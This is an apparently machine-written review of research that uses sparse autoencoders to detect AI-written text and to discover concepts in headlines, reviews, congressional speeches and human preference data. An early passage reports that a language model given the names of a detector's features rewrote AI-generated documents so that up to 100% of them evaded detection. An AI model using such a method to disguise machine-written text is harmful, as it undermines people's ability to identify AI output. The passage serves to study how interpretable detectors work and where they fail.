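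The names therefore affect which features the detector uses, but its decisions still depend on activations. The table shows how much the filter lowered detection performance on a test set that differed from the training data. The SAEs were either general or further trained on the task's texts, and the language model was either the original or a version fine-tuned to detect AI text.

| Source of the features | AUC with all features | AUC with well-named features |
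|---|---|---|
| General SAE, original model | 0.942 | 0.882 |
| SAE with extra training, original model | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| SAE with extra training, fine-tuned model | 0.831 | 0.824 |

When the SAE had extra training, dropping the poorly named features barely lowered the score. With the general SAE, dropping them lowered it by 0.06. Even so, both detectors based on the original model did better than the fine-tuned model alone, which scored 0.856. A classifier that used only measures of style, such as punctuation and parts of speech, scored 0.777.

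Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the names describe what drives the detector's decisions. For each active feature, they gave Gemini the name and had it rewrite the document to remove only the named property. If the name is right, the detector's output should change by about as much as the feature contributed. Among well-named features, the correlation between expected and actual changes was about 0.8 for academic peer reviews but only 0.41 to 0.62 for a broad mix of texts. On the mixed texts, the change went in the expected direction for 60% to 81% of features, and the low end is not far above chance. The names are useful as general guides to the detector, but they can be wrong about a single feature's effect.

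A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Asking Gemini to make AI-written documents sound more human changed the detectors' classification of at most 8.7% of them. When Gemini received the names of the active features and made three attempts, with an updated list each time, it changed the classification of 60% to 100%. The repeated attempts probably explain some of the increase, but the names contained usable information about what the detectors responded to.

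Names that pass the filter can still be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the corpus follows "Hello", the name will probably mention only "Tom", and it will get a perfect score on the test with similar documents. In an informal check, they turned a sample of names into exact search patterns and compared the matches with the activations. About half of the names were essentially perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

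If a feature's name is too broad, someone accused of using AI will find the explanation hard to contest. One of the features that counted most towards an AI verdict on peer reviews was named "the word 'thorough'". It was active in 79,708 AI-written reviews and 9,606 human ones. If it responds to that word only in certain phrases, a reviewer who used "thorough" in other phrases can't tell why one review raised suspicion and another didn't. Because the name is so concrete, the detector could search for the word instead of using the activation. This would make the explanation exact and take no more compute, but it might make the detector less accurate.

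Accurate names can also reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mostly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a period and the human texts with a space. Dugan and colleagues found a similar feature for double colons after bold headings, which was active in 54,293 peer reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. They argue that whether to keep such a feature depends on the use, since formatting that an AI model produces everywhere may be legitimate evidence. Finding a shortcut doesn't require an SAE, since Kantamneni and colleagues also found the punctuation shortcut by running an ordinary classifier over other text and looking at where it responded most.

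### The case for using SAEs on unknown concepts

These detectors look for something specified in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that this is the wrong place to look for the main value of SAEs. Their argument has four premises:

1. In some tasks a researcher starts with a concept, as when checking whether a text mentions dogs. In others the concept is the answer, as when asking what makes people click on a headline.
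2. SAEs do worse than simpler methods when the concept is known in advance.
3. The simpler methods are poorly suited to listing concepts that nobody has specified, and SAEs are well suited to it.
4. A feature's unreliability matters less in discovery, because researchers can annotate texts for the named concept and stop using the activations.

Peng and colleagues conclude that poor results on known concepts are no reason to give up on SAEs for discovery. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have picked it out as the answer beforehand. For example, surprise is a familiar concept, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks. The next sections cover whether SAEs find such concepts better than other methods do, so the rest of this section covers the other premises.

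The evidence that SAEs are weak on known concepts comes mainly from two studies of language models' internal activations. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognising basketball players by name or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared regressions on 16 or 128 SAE features with five standard classifiers that used the activations directly. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the standard classifiers alone and then with the SAE regressions included, and compared the two picks on test data. This tests whether adding an SAE improves on the standard classifiers.

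With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE regression for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy fell slightly. SAE regressions also gave no consistent gain when examples were very few, one answer was much rarer than the other, or some training labels were wrong, even though a small set of meaningful features should help most in these conditions.

Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that weak baselines may explain the small advantage for SAEs found in an earlier report. SAE regressions outperformed standard classifiers on 2.2% of 60 tasks when they used only the last token, and on 19.6% when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. That share fell to 8.7% when the standard classifiers could also use the whole text.

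*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well SAE features detect 500 concepts in text and steer a language model to write about them. Four simpler methods, including regression and asking a language model directly, were better at detection. Prompting and fine-tuning were both better at steering. The concepts came from existing lists of SAE feature names, so a feature could fail either because it was unreliable or because its name was wrong.

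Peng and colleagues offer simple explanations for both results. An SAE's activations contain less information than the numbers it was trained to rebuild, so a classifier with enough data should do better with the original numbers. The loss of 0.08 AUC on headlines is an example from text embeddings. Prompting works well for steering because developers train language models to follow instructions, and "write about baseball" is an easy instruction to follow.

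### How firm is the line between known and unknown?

Newer results make the weakness on known concepts look less severe, at least for steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced automatic feature names with tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to Stack Exchange posts. They matched each feature to tags by checking which posts activated it on a large share of tokens, and kept the 50 best pairs. Steering with these features worked almost as well as a common fine-tuning method, but still not as well as prompting. Some of the earlier failures were probably due to bad names. But better names may account for only part of the improvement, because Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, where Wu and colleagues used one for all, and selected features likely to affect the output.

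The AI-text detectors' SAE features did better on new texts than a fine-tuned detector. This is compatible with the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, who compared SAE features with regressions on the original model's ordinary activations and found that the SAE features rarely did better. Fine-tuning can make a model rely on details of its training texts, so a regression on the original model's activations might have generalised as well as the SAE features did.

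Peng and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that the most important problems, such as making a model less sycophantic, involve known concepts, so an advantage in discovery wouldn't justify much more research on SAEs. They answer that many questions in the social sciences, health and the auditing of AI systems require concepts that nobody has listed. The second is that their distinction between known and unknown concepts is too strong, because SAEs may also prove useful for known ones. They accept this possibility and claim only a comparative advantage in discovery.

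A further objection is that discovery includes a step much like detection. To find what predicts clicks, the lasso has to predict clicks from SAE activations, and it can't use any information that the SAE lost. The SAE's weakness at prediction therefore matters even when the concept is unknown. The 0.08 drop on headlines may reflect the loss of concepts that a researcher would have wanted. An SAE can still be the best available tool for discovery, since raw embeddings don't come with readable concepts.

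### Does annotation catch unreliable features?

Annotating held-out texts helps catch one important error. If a feature's name describes something unrelated to the outcome, the annotations will usually show this, and the researcher won't publish a false hypothesis. But in detection and steering, an unreliable feature directly causes wrong answers.

Annotation doesn't reveal when a good feature has a bad name, as with the worse name for the Yelp feature about billing disputes. On the three real datasets, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were significant on held-out data. The other 15 could include features that predicted the outcome only by luck, names that repeated other hypotheses, and real concepts with the wrong names, but the count alone doesn't show how many of each there were.

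A researcher can look for lost concepts by testing the activations and the annotations separately on validation data. If feature 417's activations have an R-squared of 0.30 and its annotations only 0.02, the name or the annotator fails to capture something the feature measures. The researcher can then try other names, but should do so before the final test, because choosing a name after seeing the held-out results would make those results too optimistic.

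Other concepts are lost before annotation begins. Peng and colleagues note that a feature can be inactive on some headlines that contain its concept, and say that researchers can catch such problems later. They can do so only if the lasso selects the feature. If feature 417 missed half of the reviews about rude staff, its covariance with the rating would fall by about half, and the lasso might leave it out. Nobody would then name it or annotate reviews for it.

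A wrong name can also pass a significance test on held-out data. Suppose feature 417 responds to long waits, but a language model names it "mentions rude or aggressive staff". Reviews that fit the name do have much lower ratings, so the hypothesis will be significant. If the annotations are sound, the finding is true of the reviews, but it isn't evidence that the feature detects rude staff. A wrong name that describes a complaint has a good chance of passing in a corpus where almost any complaint predicts a low rating.

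If the researcher only wants to report what goes with low ratings, the main harm is that the list may omit long waits. The harm is greater if a restaurant chain sees the successful test and uses feature 417's activations to find branches with rude staff because annotating every review would cost too much. The chain would then send its staff to politeness courses when it should have hired more cooks.

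## Tests against human labels and rival methods

A test on held-out data shows whether a named concept predicts the outcome, but not which concepts are missing from the vocabulary. The recall of concepts measures the share of the important concepts in a corpus that the vocabulary includes. It applies to the whole vocabulary, unlike a name's recall, which applies to a single feature. If low restaurant ratings have ten main reasons and the vocabulary includes seven of them, its recall of concepts is 0.7.

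Nobody knows how many reasons a real corpus contains, so researchers can calculate this number only on texts that people have already labelled. They hide the labels and check how many a method recovers. *Beyond Top Words* (2026), which builds a topic model from SAEs trained on document embeddings, also uses human category labels as its standard, to limit subjective judgement.

### Recovering hidden topics

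Movva and colleagues built three such tests from two labelled corpora. The first contains 11,979 Wikipedia articles that the site's editors sorted into 69 narrow categories. The second contains about 21,000 US congressional bills that people sorted into 70 narrow topics, such as the tax code.

The Wiki-5 test labels every article in the five largest categories 1 and every other article 0. About 15% of the articles get a 1. HypotheSAEs receives the articles and labels, but not the categories, and must return five hypotheses. A perfect answer would describe the five categories. Wiki-15 does the same with the fifteen largest categories, and Bills with the five largest topics.

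To score the answers, GPT-4o-mini annotates 2,000 held-out texts for each hypothesis. An algorithm then pairs each hypothesis with one category to maximize the overall correlation between the annotations and the human labels. Each pair gets an F1 score, which compares the annotations with the human labels, and a surface similarity score, which compares the meanings of the hypothesis and the category (1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for related, 0 for different). Xu and colleagues later reused this similarity measure. These are the five pairs from Wiki-5.

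| Wikipedia category | Hypothesis: the article is about... | F1 | Surface similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of The Simpsons | episodes of The Simpsons | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Roads in the northeastern US | a New York State Route | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Atlantic tropical cyclones | hurricanes or tropical storms | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Performers, groups and composers | a rock band or a musical act | 0.39 | 0.5 |
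| Battles since 1800 | a historical battle | 0.36 | 0.5 |

The average F1 is 0.58 and the average surface similarity is 0.70. Concept recall is 0.4 if only hypotheses with the same meaning count as matches, and 1.0 if related ones count too.

The two scores differ on which matches are good. GPT-4o judged the storm hypothesis to have the same meaning as its category, although it leaves out the Atlantic. If the hypothesis fits every article in the category, its F1 of 0.52 means only 35% of the articles it fits belong there, and the rest are presumably about storms elsewhere. The hypothesis about New York roads is too narrow but has a higher F1, probably because articles about New York roads make up much of the category.

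All five hypotheses are useful for learning what the corpus contains, but "a historical battle" would match too many wrong articles for someone who needs to pick out battles since 1800. That name may still describe its feature accurately. The SAE for Wiki-5 had only 32 features, so it could not have a separate feature for each of the 69 categories.

The test also covers only the largest categories. The five in Wiki-5 each contain about 3% of the articles, while the smallest in the corpus contain less than 1%. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from a dictionary, so recall over all 69 categories would probably be lower.

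### Three other ways to find the topics

Movva and colleagues ran the same tests on three other methods. One was BERTopic, a 2022 topic model that groups texts with similar embeddings, so each text has at most one topic. They used the lasso to select the topics that best predicted the label and a language model to name them.

NLParam (2024) trains a small neural network, with a layer of only a few neurons, to predict the outcome from the embeddings. A language model proposes names for these neurons. NLParam then annotates the training texts for each name and keeps the name only if the annotations improve the prediction.

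HypoGeniC, also from 2024, generates hypotheses without using embeddings. It shows a language model labelled examples, asks for hypotheses and scores them on more examples. It then asks for new ones based on the examples that the current hypotheses got wrong.

| Method | Wiki-5: F1 | Similarity | Wiki-15: F1 | Similarity | Bills: F1 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
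| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Of the rival methods, BERTopic came closest to HypotheSAEs. On Bills, its hypotheses were closer in meaning to the human topics than those of HypotheSAEs, and its F1 was only 0.02 lower. The paper's abstract reports a lead of at least 0.06 in F1 for HypotheSAEs, but that figure is an average over the three tests. On Wiki-5, BERTopic returned redundant hypotheses about state highways and missed the topic of battles.

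These labels suit BERTopic well because each article or bill has exactly one narrow topic, so HypotheSAEs doing at least as well on most scores is a good sign for it. But because the labels cover only subject matter, the tests can't show whether either method would recover concepts such as sarcasm or politeness, which can occur in a text on any subject.

NLParam and HypoGeniC did much worse, probably in part because of how the tests combine topics. In Wiki-5, the articles labelled 1 include cartoon episodes, storms and roads, which have nothing obvious in common. A language model that compares a few of them with other articles can find little that sets them apart. NLParam's network only has to predict the label, which doesn't require a separate neuron for each category. HypotheSAEs and BERTopic both look for patterns in the texts before they use the label.

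The large gaps may not carry over to real data, because real outcomes are usually less artificial. Low-rated restaurant reviews, for example, tend to be complaints. However, Xu and colleagues also found that SAE features matched the meaning of known differences between sets of bills more closely than direct prompting did.

### Headlines, reviews and speeches

The three real datasets have no list of correct answers. Each method returned 20 hypotheses per dataset. Movva and colleagues counted how many were significant on held-out texts in a regression that included all 20, and measured how well the 20 together predicted the outcome.

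| Method | Headlines: significant | AUC | Yelp: significant | R-squared | Congress: significant | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 0.69 | 15 | 0.76 | 15 | 0.70 |
| NLParam | 5 | 0.66 | 11 | 0.58 | 8 | 0.65 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 0.62 | 12 | 0.65 | 10 | 0.64 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 0.65 | 12 | 0.78 | 5 | 0.68 |

Of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs, 45 were significant, compared with 24 for NLParam, 23 for BERTopic and 20 for HypoGeniC. The lead was largest on headlines and smallest on Yelp. BERTopic had only one significant result on headlines, probably because the task is to compare two headlines for the same article, which usually share a topic.

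The number of significant hypotheses favors varied lists, because repeats usually don't count. This is sensible if variety is the goal, but a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. On Yelp, one of NLParam's significant hypotheses was "comments on portion size", with a separation score of 0.02 stars. The count is also a weak guide to predictive performance. On headlines, HypotheSAEs had three times as many significant hypotheses as NLParam, but its AUC was only 0.03 higher.

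HypoGeniC predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs. Movva and colleagues discount this result because HypoGeniC's strongest hypotheses nearly restate the question. "Expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" has an R-squared of 0.67 on its own, but a restaurant owner already knows that disappointed customers give low ratings. The objection is fair, but it also applies to some HypotheSAEs hypotheses, such as "mentions mediocrity or averageness of food or experience". A higher AUC or R-squared is therefore weak evidence of a better vocabulary, even where HypotheSAEs has the higher score.

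The published lists also give a rough idea of recall on real data, because one method's list can include concepts that another missed. On Yelp, NLParam and HypoGeniC both found that long waits go with low ratings, and BERTopic found problems with delivery orders and wrong opening hours. None of these is among the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs. Long waits had an R-squared of 0.30 in HypoGeniC's list and delivery problems had 0.25 in BERTopic's, so neither is a minor concept.

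The SAE may well have had features for them, but the lasso could have left those features out because they overlapped with features for bad service. A longer list might have included them. HypotheSAEs was the only method with significant hypotheses about food poisoning and dishonest business practices. A researcher who wants high recall should therefore run more than one method, especially since BERTopic costs so little.

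### How much of the lead comes from the SAE

HypotheSAEs differs from its rivals both in using an SAE and in how it selects and names features. To isolate the SAE's effect, Movva and colleagues replaced it with something simpler and left the other steps unchanged. In one version, the lasso selected directly from the embedding's 1,536 dimensions, and in another it selected from 256 principal components. In a third, a small network learned 20 neurons that predicted the outcome.

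| Source of the features | Significant hypotheses, of 60 | Average F1 of names |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 45 | 0.84 |
| Raw embedding numbers | 30 | 0.55 |
| Outcome-trained network | 27 | 0.64 |
| Principal components | 23 | 0.55 |

The SAE's features were much easier to name accurately, and they led to 50% more significant hypotheses than the best alternative. Average predictive performance hardly changed, at 0.72 with the SAE and 0.70 or 0.71 without it.

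Even with raw embedding numbers in place of SAE features, the method found 30 significant hypotheses, more than any of the three rivals. So some of its lead comes from selecting features with the lasso and naming them by contrast, not from the SAE. A hypothesis can also be significant even if it describes its feature badly. The names for raw embedding numbers described them poorly, but half of them still predicted the outcome on new texts.

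### Human ratings and costs

For the version of the paper published at ICML, a machine learning conference, three computational social scientists who were not authors rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and Congress. They saw the hypotheses in random order and answered two yes/no questions about each. The first was whether it helped them understand what predicts the outcome and was worth exploring further. The second was whether its meaning was clear enough to apply to new texts.

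By majority vote, raters found 24 of the 30 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs helpful and 29 interpretable. Twenty-three were both, compared with 7 for BERTopic, the next best method. But BERTopic had only 11 significant hypotheses to rate, so the difference in percentages was much smaller, with 77% for HypotheSAEs and 64% for BERTopic. The raters judged only the wording, so their answers are not evidence that the names matched the features.

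At January 2025 prices, HypotheSAEs also cost far less to run on the Congress dataset than the two methods that rely most on language models.

| Method | Cost | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | $0.19 | 3 |
| HypotheSAEs | $1.29 | 18 |
| HypoGeniC | $11.02 | 575 |
| NLParam | $69.92 | 905 |

Prices have changed since then, but the gap comes mainly from the number of annotations, which grows with corpus size for NLParam and HypoGeniC. On Congress, NLParam processed 414 million tokens with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 7 million for HypotheSAEs.

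### Was the comparison fair?

Because of these costs, NLParam and HypoGeniC learned from at most 20,000 texts. This was the whole training set for headlines and for the recovery tests, but only a tenth of the Yelp reviews and less than a fifth of the congressional excerpts. The limit probably did not decide the results, because HypotheSAEs' lead was largest on headlines, where all the methods had the same data, and HypoGeniC did best on Yelp, where it had the smallest share of the data.

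The choice of language model is a bigger concern because HypotheSAEs, BERTopic and NLParam used GPT-4o to propose names or hypotheses, while HypoGeniC used its default, the weaker GPT-4o-mini, even though it relies more than the others on the model to generate ideas. Movva and colleagues also adjusted the SAE's size and BERTopic's minimum cluster size for each dataset, but left most NLParam and HypoGeniC settings at their defaults.

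GPT-4o-mini annotated the held-out texts for every method, so the annotator's general strictness was the same for all, but some names are easier to annotate than others. "Mentions food poisoning" leaves less room for error than "uses strong emotional language". Annotation errors can hide real concepts. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026) randomly flipped some of the headline annotations for their own method, ExperiGen. The number of significant hypotheses fell from 18 to 15 when they flipped 10%, and to 12 when they flipped 20%. Methods with vaguer hypotheses may therefore have had fewer significant ones partly because of annotation errors. Vagueness is still a weakness for users, since a vague concept is also hard to apply by hand.

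Newer language models could change the ranking. Using OpenAI's o3 instead of a small Qwen3 model to propose hypotheses raised ExperiGen's accuracy on headlines from 60% to 70%. HypotheSAEs would probably gain less, because much of its loss on headlines occurs in the SAE, before a language model names any features.

### What other teams found

ExperiGen uses two language-model agents. One proposes a hypothesis, and the other writes code to test it, controls for other explanations and reports the results so that the first can revise the hypothesis. Sengupta and colleagues compared ExperiGen with HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC on ten tasks, including detecting fake hotel reviews and predicting which image people will remember. They mostly used Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, to generate the hypotheses.

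In their counts, HypotheSAEs found 76 significant hypotheses over the ten tasks and HypoGeniC found 37, close to the ratio of 45 to 20 that Movva and colleagues reported earlier. ExperiGen found 157.

HypotheSAEs did less well at prediction. When GPT-4o used the hypotheses, HypoGeniC was more accurate on eight of the ten tasks. On fake hotel reviews, for example, its accuracy was 76%, compared with 63% for HypotheSAEs. GPT-4o also did better than HypotheSAEs on eight tasks when it reasoned about each example without any hypotheses.

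One likely reason is dataset size. HypotheSAEs outperformed HypoGeniC only on congressional speeches, which had by far the most training texts (40,000). Six of the other tasks had 1,600 examples or fewer, and an SAE can't learn many reliable features from so little. A language model can also use what it learned about fake reviews in its own training. For a small corpus, direct prompting is therefore a serious alternative, or a researcher could use an SAE already trained on a larger collection.

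This comparison also calls for caution because the researchers were testing their own method against others, and ExperiGen could use information outside the text, such as posting times. Five of the tasks came from HypoBench, a benchmark that developers of HypoGeniC helped create.

Sengupta and colleagues also checked whether "I ask unanimous consent" marks Republican speakers or just the majority party. Members of the majority party used the phrase about three times as often as members of the minority. Once the researchers accounted for majority status, party made almost no difference, and in a Congress with a Democratic majority, Democrats used the phrase more. When data scientists reviewed significant hypotheses, they rejected 20% to 25% of those from earlier methods and fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's. The 45 significant hypotheses probably include a few more like the one about unanimous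 consent.

Two other comparisons used SAEs on a language model's internal activations. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* compared one model's responses with those of others. It measured the share of responses that at least one hypothesis identified as the target model's, a useful substitute for recall when there is no list of correct answers. SAE hypotheses covered more responses than a language model's hypotheses in comparisons of several models, but about the same number or slightly fewer in comparisons of two. This suggests that reading examples directly is enough for a simple comparison.

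Yan and colleagues looked for changes in how a model played Diplomacy during training. Other language models saw two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came first, with and without a hypothesis. The hypothesis significantly improved the guesses for 45% of single SAE features and 90% of grouped features, compared with 21% of the hypotheses that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from summaries of the games.

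The excerpts were only 250 tokens long, which put the summary-based hypotheses at a disadvantage. One such hypothesis, about proposing pacts while secretly planning to attack the same powers, is much harder to recognise in a few sentences than an SAE feature for royal titles.

Experts on the game gave high ratings to both the grouped features and the summary-based hypotheses. But when Yan and colleagues had people use hypotheses in a task, most of the language model's hypotheses didn't help, and some SAE features that had seemed interesting and helpful made people perform worse. The ratings that Movva and colleagues collected may also not show whether a hypothesis helps in practice, because their raters judged whether it seemed helpful without using it.

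## Finding concepts nobody specified in advance

The main reason to learn a vocabulary from data is that it may include concepts nobody would have put on a list. Whether SAEs find such concepts depends partly on whose list they are compared against.

### Three meanings of "unanticipated"

A concept can be new in the sense that earlier studies of the same outcome didn't include it. This kind of newness is the easiest to test, because researchers can add the concept to a regression that includes the earlier findings and check whether it improves the prediction. But earlier researchers may have left the concept out because it was too obvious to report.

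A concept can also be one that an analyst would not have listed before seeing the results. This depends on the analyst, since a restaurant manager and a computer scientist would list different reasons for bad reviews. A direct test would be to ask experts for their lists first. Movva and colleagues instead showed experts the finished hypotheses and asked whether these were helpful, but a result can seem obvious once someone has read it. A practical substitute is to ask a language model for ideas and see whether it proposes the same concept.

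Finally, people may know a concept without knowing how it relates to the outcome. For example, an editor may not know that headlines with a question for the reader get fewer clicks.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* compares the usual practice in economics, measuring what researchers already think is important, to looking for lost keys only under a streetlight. Measuring thousands of concepts at once avoids this, but unexpected findings need stronger evidence than expected ones. Suppose a test detects 80% of true hypotheses and wrongly passes 5% of false ones. If 90% of the hypotheses tested are true, fewer than 1% of the significant results will be false, but if only 10% are true, as may happen with surprising ideas, 36% will be. So it matters whether anyone has confirmed a discovery in new data or in an experiment.

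### What earlier studies of speeches and headlines missed

Gentzkow and colleagues' 2016 study of congressional speeches lists 150 phrases typical of Republicans and 150 typical of Democrats. Movva and colleagues counted all 300 in each speech, and a regression on the counts predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Of the 100 hypotheses produced in one run, 33 were significant, and adding these to the regression raised the AUC to 0.74. Twenty-eight of the 33 remained significant when the regression included the phrase counts.

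Most of the hypotheses therefore contain information that the phrases lack, but their concepts aren't necessarily new. For example, the hypothesis "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices" can add information because it covers criticism in other words and excludes praise. But a reader of the old Democratic list might well have guessed it, since "oil companies" was already there. A better candidate for a new concept is criticizing how the government allocates resources by contrasting needs at home with actions abroad, since no two- or three-word phrase expresses that.

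Anyone who followed US politics in 2005 would have proposed many of the other hypotheses, such as that Democrats criticised tax breaks for the wealthy and the handling of the Iraq war. The hypothesis linking "I ask unanimous consent" to Republicans was less obvious, but the phrase may be typical of whichever party holds the majority.

For headlines, the comparison was with a 2024 study by Batista and Ross, which also used a language model to generate hypotheses and validated five of them with human annotators. Those five predicted which headline got more clicks with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 significant hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 stayed significant. Having more hypotheses is an advantage, but the earlier five seem to have contributed little, since the 20 from HypotheSAEs reached 0.69 without them.

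The regression didn't include the findings of other headline studies, which had used word dictionaries. Some of the new hypotheses refine those findings. Banerjee and Urminsky (2024) had found that emotionally intense words raise the click rate, and HypotheSAEs found the same for references to being surprised, shocked or unprepared. The second finding is easier for an editor to apply, but the idea behind it was already in the literature.

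The lists from the three rival methods show which headline concepts other automatic methods also found. The table gives separation scores in brackets.

| Hypothesis from HypotheSAEs | Closest significant hypothesis from a rival |
|---|---|
| Being surprised or shocked (0.16) | An element of surprise (NLParam, 0.14) |
| Video content (0.13) | Emotional reactions to short videos (BERTopic, 0.15) |
| A question to the reader (−0.12) | A rhetorical question (NLParam, −0.12; HypoGeniC, −0.11) |
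| Actions that help a community (−0.16) | An inspiring transformation (NLParam, −0.08), only loosely related |
| Environmental issues (−0.15) | None |
| Collective human responsibility (−0.13) | None |
| Politicians or politics (−0.10) | None |

The competing methods also found surprise, video and questions, so those concepts didn't require an SAE. Their lists contain no counterpart to environmental issues, collective responsibility or politics, all of which are associated with fewer clicks. Any editor could name these subjects, so the new finding may be that they put readers off.

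The Upworthy experiments can't confirm that, because they randomised whole headlines rather than single properties. Movva and colleagues describe the concepts as hypotheses for further study and validation.

### Rerunning published economics studies

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* reanalyses texts from three published economics papers. In one type of study it covers, researchers give a piece of information to randomly chosen participants and ask all participants to describe their reactions in their own words. An existing SAE for a language model turns each answer into about 10,000 yes/no values, one per feature. The method then tests each feature for a difference between participants who got the information and those who didn't.

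With so many tests, a rule that allows no false findings would also reject many true ones. The method instead limits the chance of k or more false findings, where the researcher chooses k. A researcher who can tolerate two errors in a long list sets k to 3 and gets more discoveries than the stricter rule would allow. The procedure works with a few hundred texts, too few to train a new SAE.

The reanalysis reproduced some of the published findings, added detail to others and found new ones. Because the information was randomly assigned, differences between the groups can be attributed to it. However, the tests use feature activations, and the features are named only afterwards, so a wrong name can make the reported finding false even when the effect is real. This would happen, for example, if a feature that detects worry about prices were named "mentions politics". The method therefore scores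 each name on held-out texts. These scores matter more here than in HypotheSAEs, where the final test uses only the name.

### What a prompted model misses

Xu and colleagues also tried direct prompting on their bill summaries with known differences. When the relevant bills were common, prompting scored 0.32 for similarity to the true differences, and an ordinary lasso on SAE features scored 0.56. When the relevant bills were rare in one of the sets, prompting scored 0.07 and the lasso 0.39. Versions of the prompting method that accounted for the covariates did no better.

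Yet a language model given examples of the true differences scored more than 0.7, so it can describe a difference well when the right texts are in its prompt. Much of the SAE's contribution to discovery may therefore come from selecting those texts, which a person or a model reading a small sample can't do for rare concepts.

Prompting can also get a model past its first ideas. In ExperiGen, a system by Sengupta and colleagues, the agent that proposes hypotheses is given those already validated and told not to reuse their variables. This keeps the system from repeatedly returning the same obvious idea, although an idea that is new to the system may still be well known. The agent can suggest variables such as text length, reading difficulty or timing, as well as ones based on meaning.

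### Explaining why people prefer one answer

Developers often train chatbots on preference data, in which people compare two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. The data record the choice but usually not the reason. Researchers can test reasons they already suspect, such as length or flattery, but this won't reveal the ones they don't suspect. *What’s In My Human Feedback?* uses an SAE to look for both, with a method called WIMHF:

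1. It embeds the two responses, subtracts one embedding from the other, and trains an SAE on the differences. The dictionary has 32 features, of which about four are active per pair. A positive activation means that the first response has more of the property, and a negative one means that the second does. It is a Matryoshka SAE, whose first eight features must also reconstruct the differences on their own.
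2. GPT-5 names each feature, and the method drops names that don't correlate significantly with their features.
3. For each remaining feature, a logistic regression estimates how the feature relates to people's choices:

```
Pr(first response chosen) = σ(α + β × z + γ × ℓ)
```

Here z is the feature's activation, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts any number into a probability. Including ℓ keeps a feature from seeming to matter just because it goes with longer answers. The results are changes in win rate, so −31 percentage points could mean that a response wins 34% of the time instead of 65%.

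Without using people's choices, the first two steps find what the researchers call measurable preferences, the ways in which the responses in a dataset differ. If paired responses never differ in their use of emojis, the dataset can't show whether people like emojis. In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the responses differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with a sensitive question at all. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differ more in content. Raters had the same instructions in both datasets. A developer can use these steps to check whether a dataset contains the intended variety before paying anyone to rate the responses.

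The third step finds expressed preferences, the differences that predict people's choices. The researchers analysed seven datasets after removing questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics problems. To see how much the features miss, they compared the features' predictions with those from the embeddings and from a reward model, a language model trained to predict the choices directly. The table gives the AUC of each for the five datasets they discuss most. The last column gives the SAE's gain over guessing (an AUC of 0.5) as a share of the reward model's gain.

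| Dataset | Reward model | Embeddings | SAE features | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 30% |

On average, the features kept 67% of the reward model's gain and 84% of the embeddings' gain. They missed little of the predictive information on LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, but most of it on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. Some of the missing information probably depends on how a response relates to its prompt, since letting the regression on embeddings use interactions between prompt and response raised its AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

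A list of 32 features is also far from complete. For Community Alignment, a dictionary of 128 features gave 72 distinct, well-named features, compared with 24 from the standard dictionary of 32. The larger dictionaries didn't predict choices any better on average, so the researchers preferred the shorter list. Someone looking for unanticipated concepts might prefer a longer one, since a concept can be interesting without improving the overall prediction.

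### Did the features match people's own reasons?

Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred a response. WIMHF didn't use these explanations, so they provide an independent check. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether any of the four most active features matched the explanation. At least one matched for 60.4% of the pairs, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

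The match with inactive features shows that the judge was fairly lenient, or that some names are broad enough to fit many explanations. The difference of 27 percentage points is the better measure of agreement. Perfect agreement isn't a reasonable target, because many explanations are brief and people don't always know why they prefer something.

This check supports the features' accuracy but also counts against their novelty. Every feature matched at least 32 explanations, so a researcher who read all the explanations could in principle have found the same concepts. The method is more useful when there are no explanations to read, as with most preference datasets.

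Three machine learning researchers from outside the team rated 47 features that predicted choices in five datasets. By majority, they found all 47 clear enough to apply and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. They weren't asked whether they had expected the preferences. Some of the preferences were already well known, such as a preference for direct answers and structured formatting.

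### The preference against refusals

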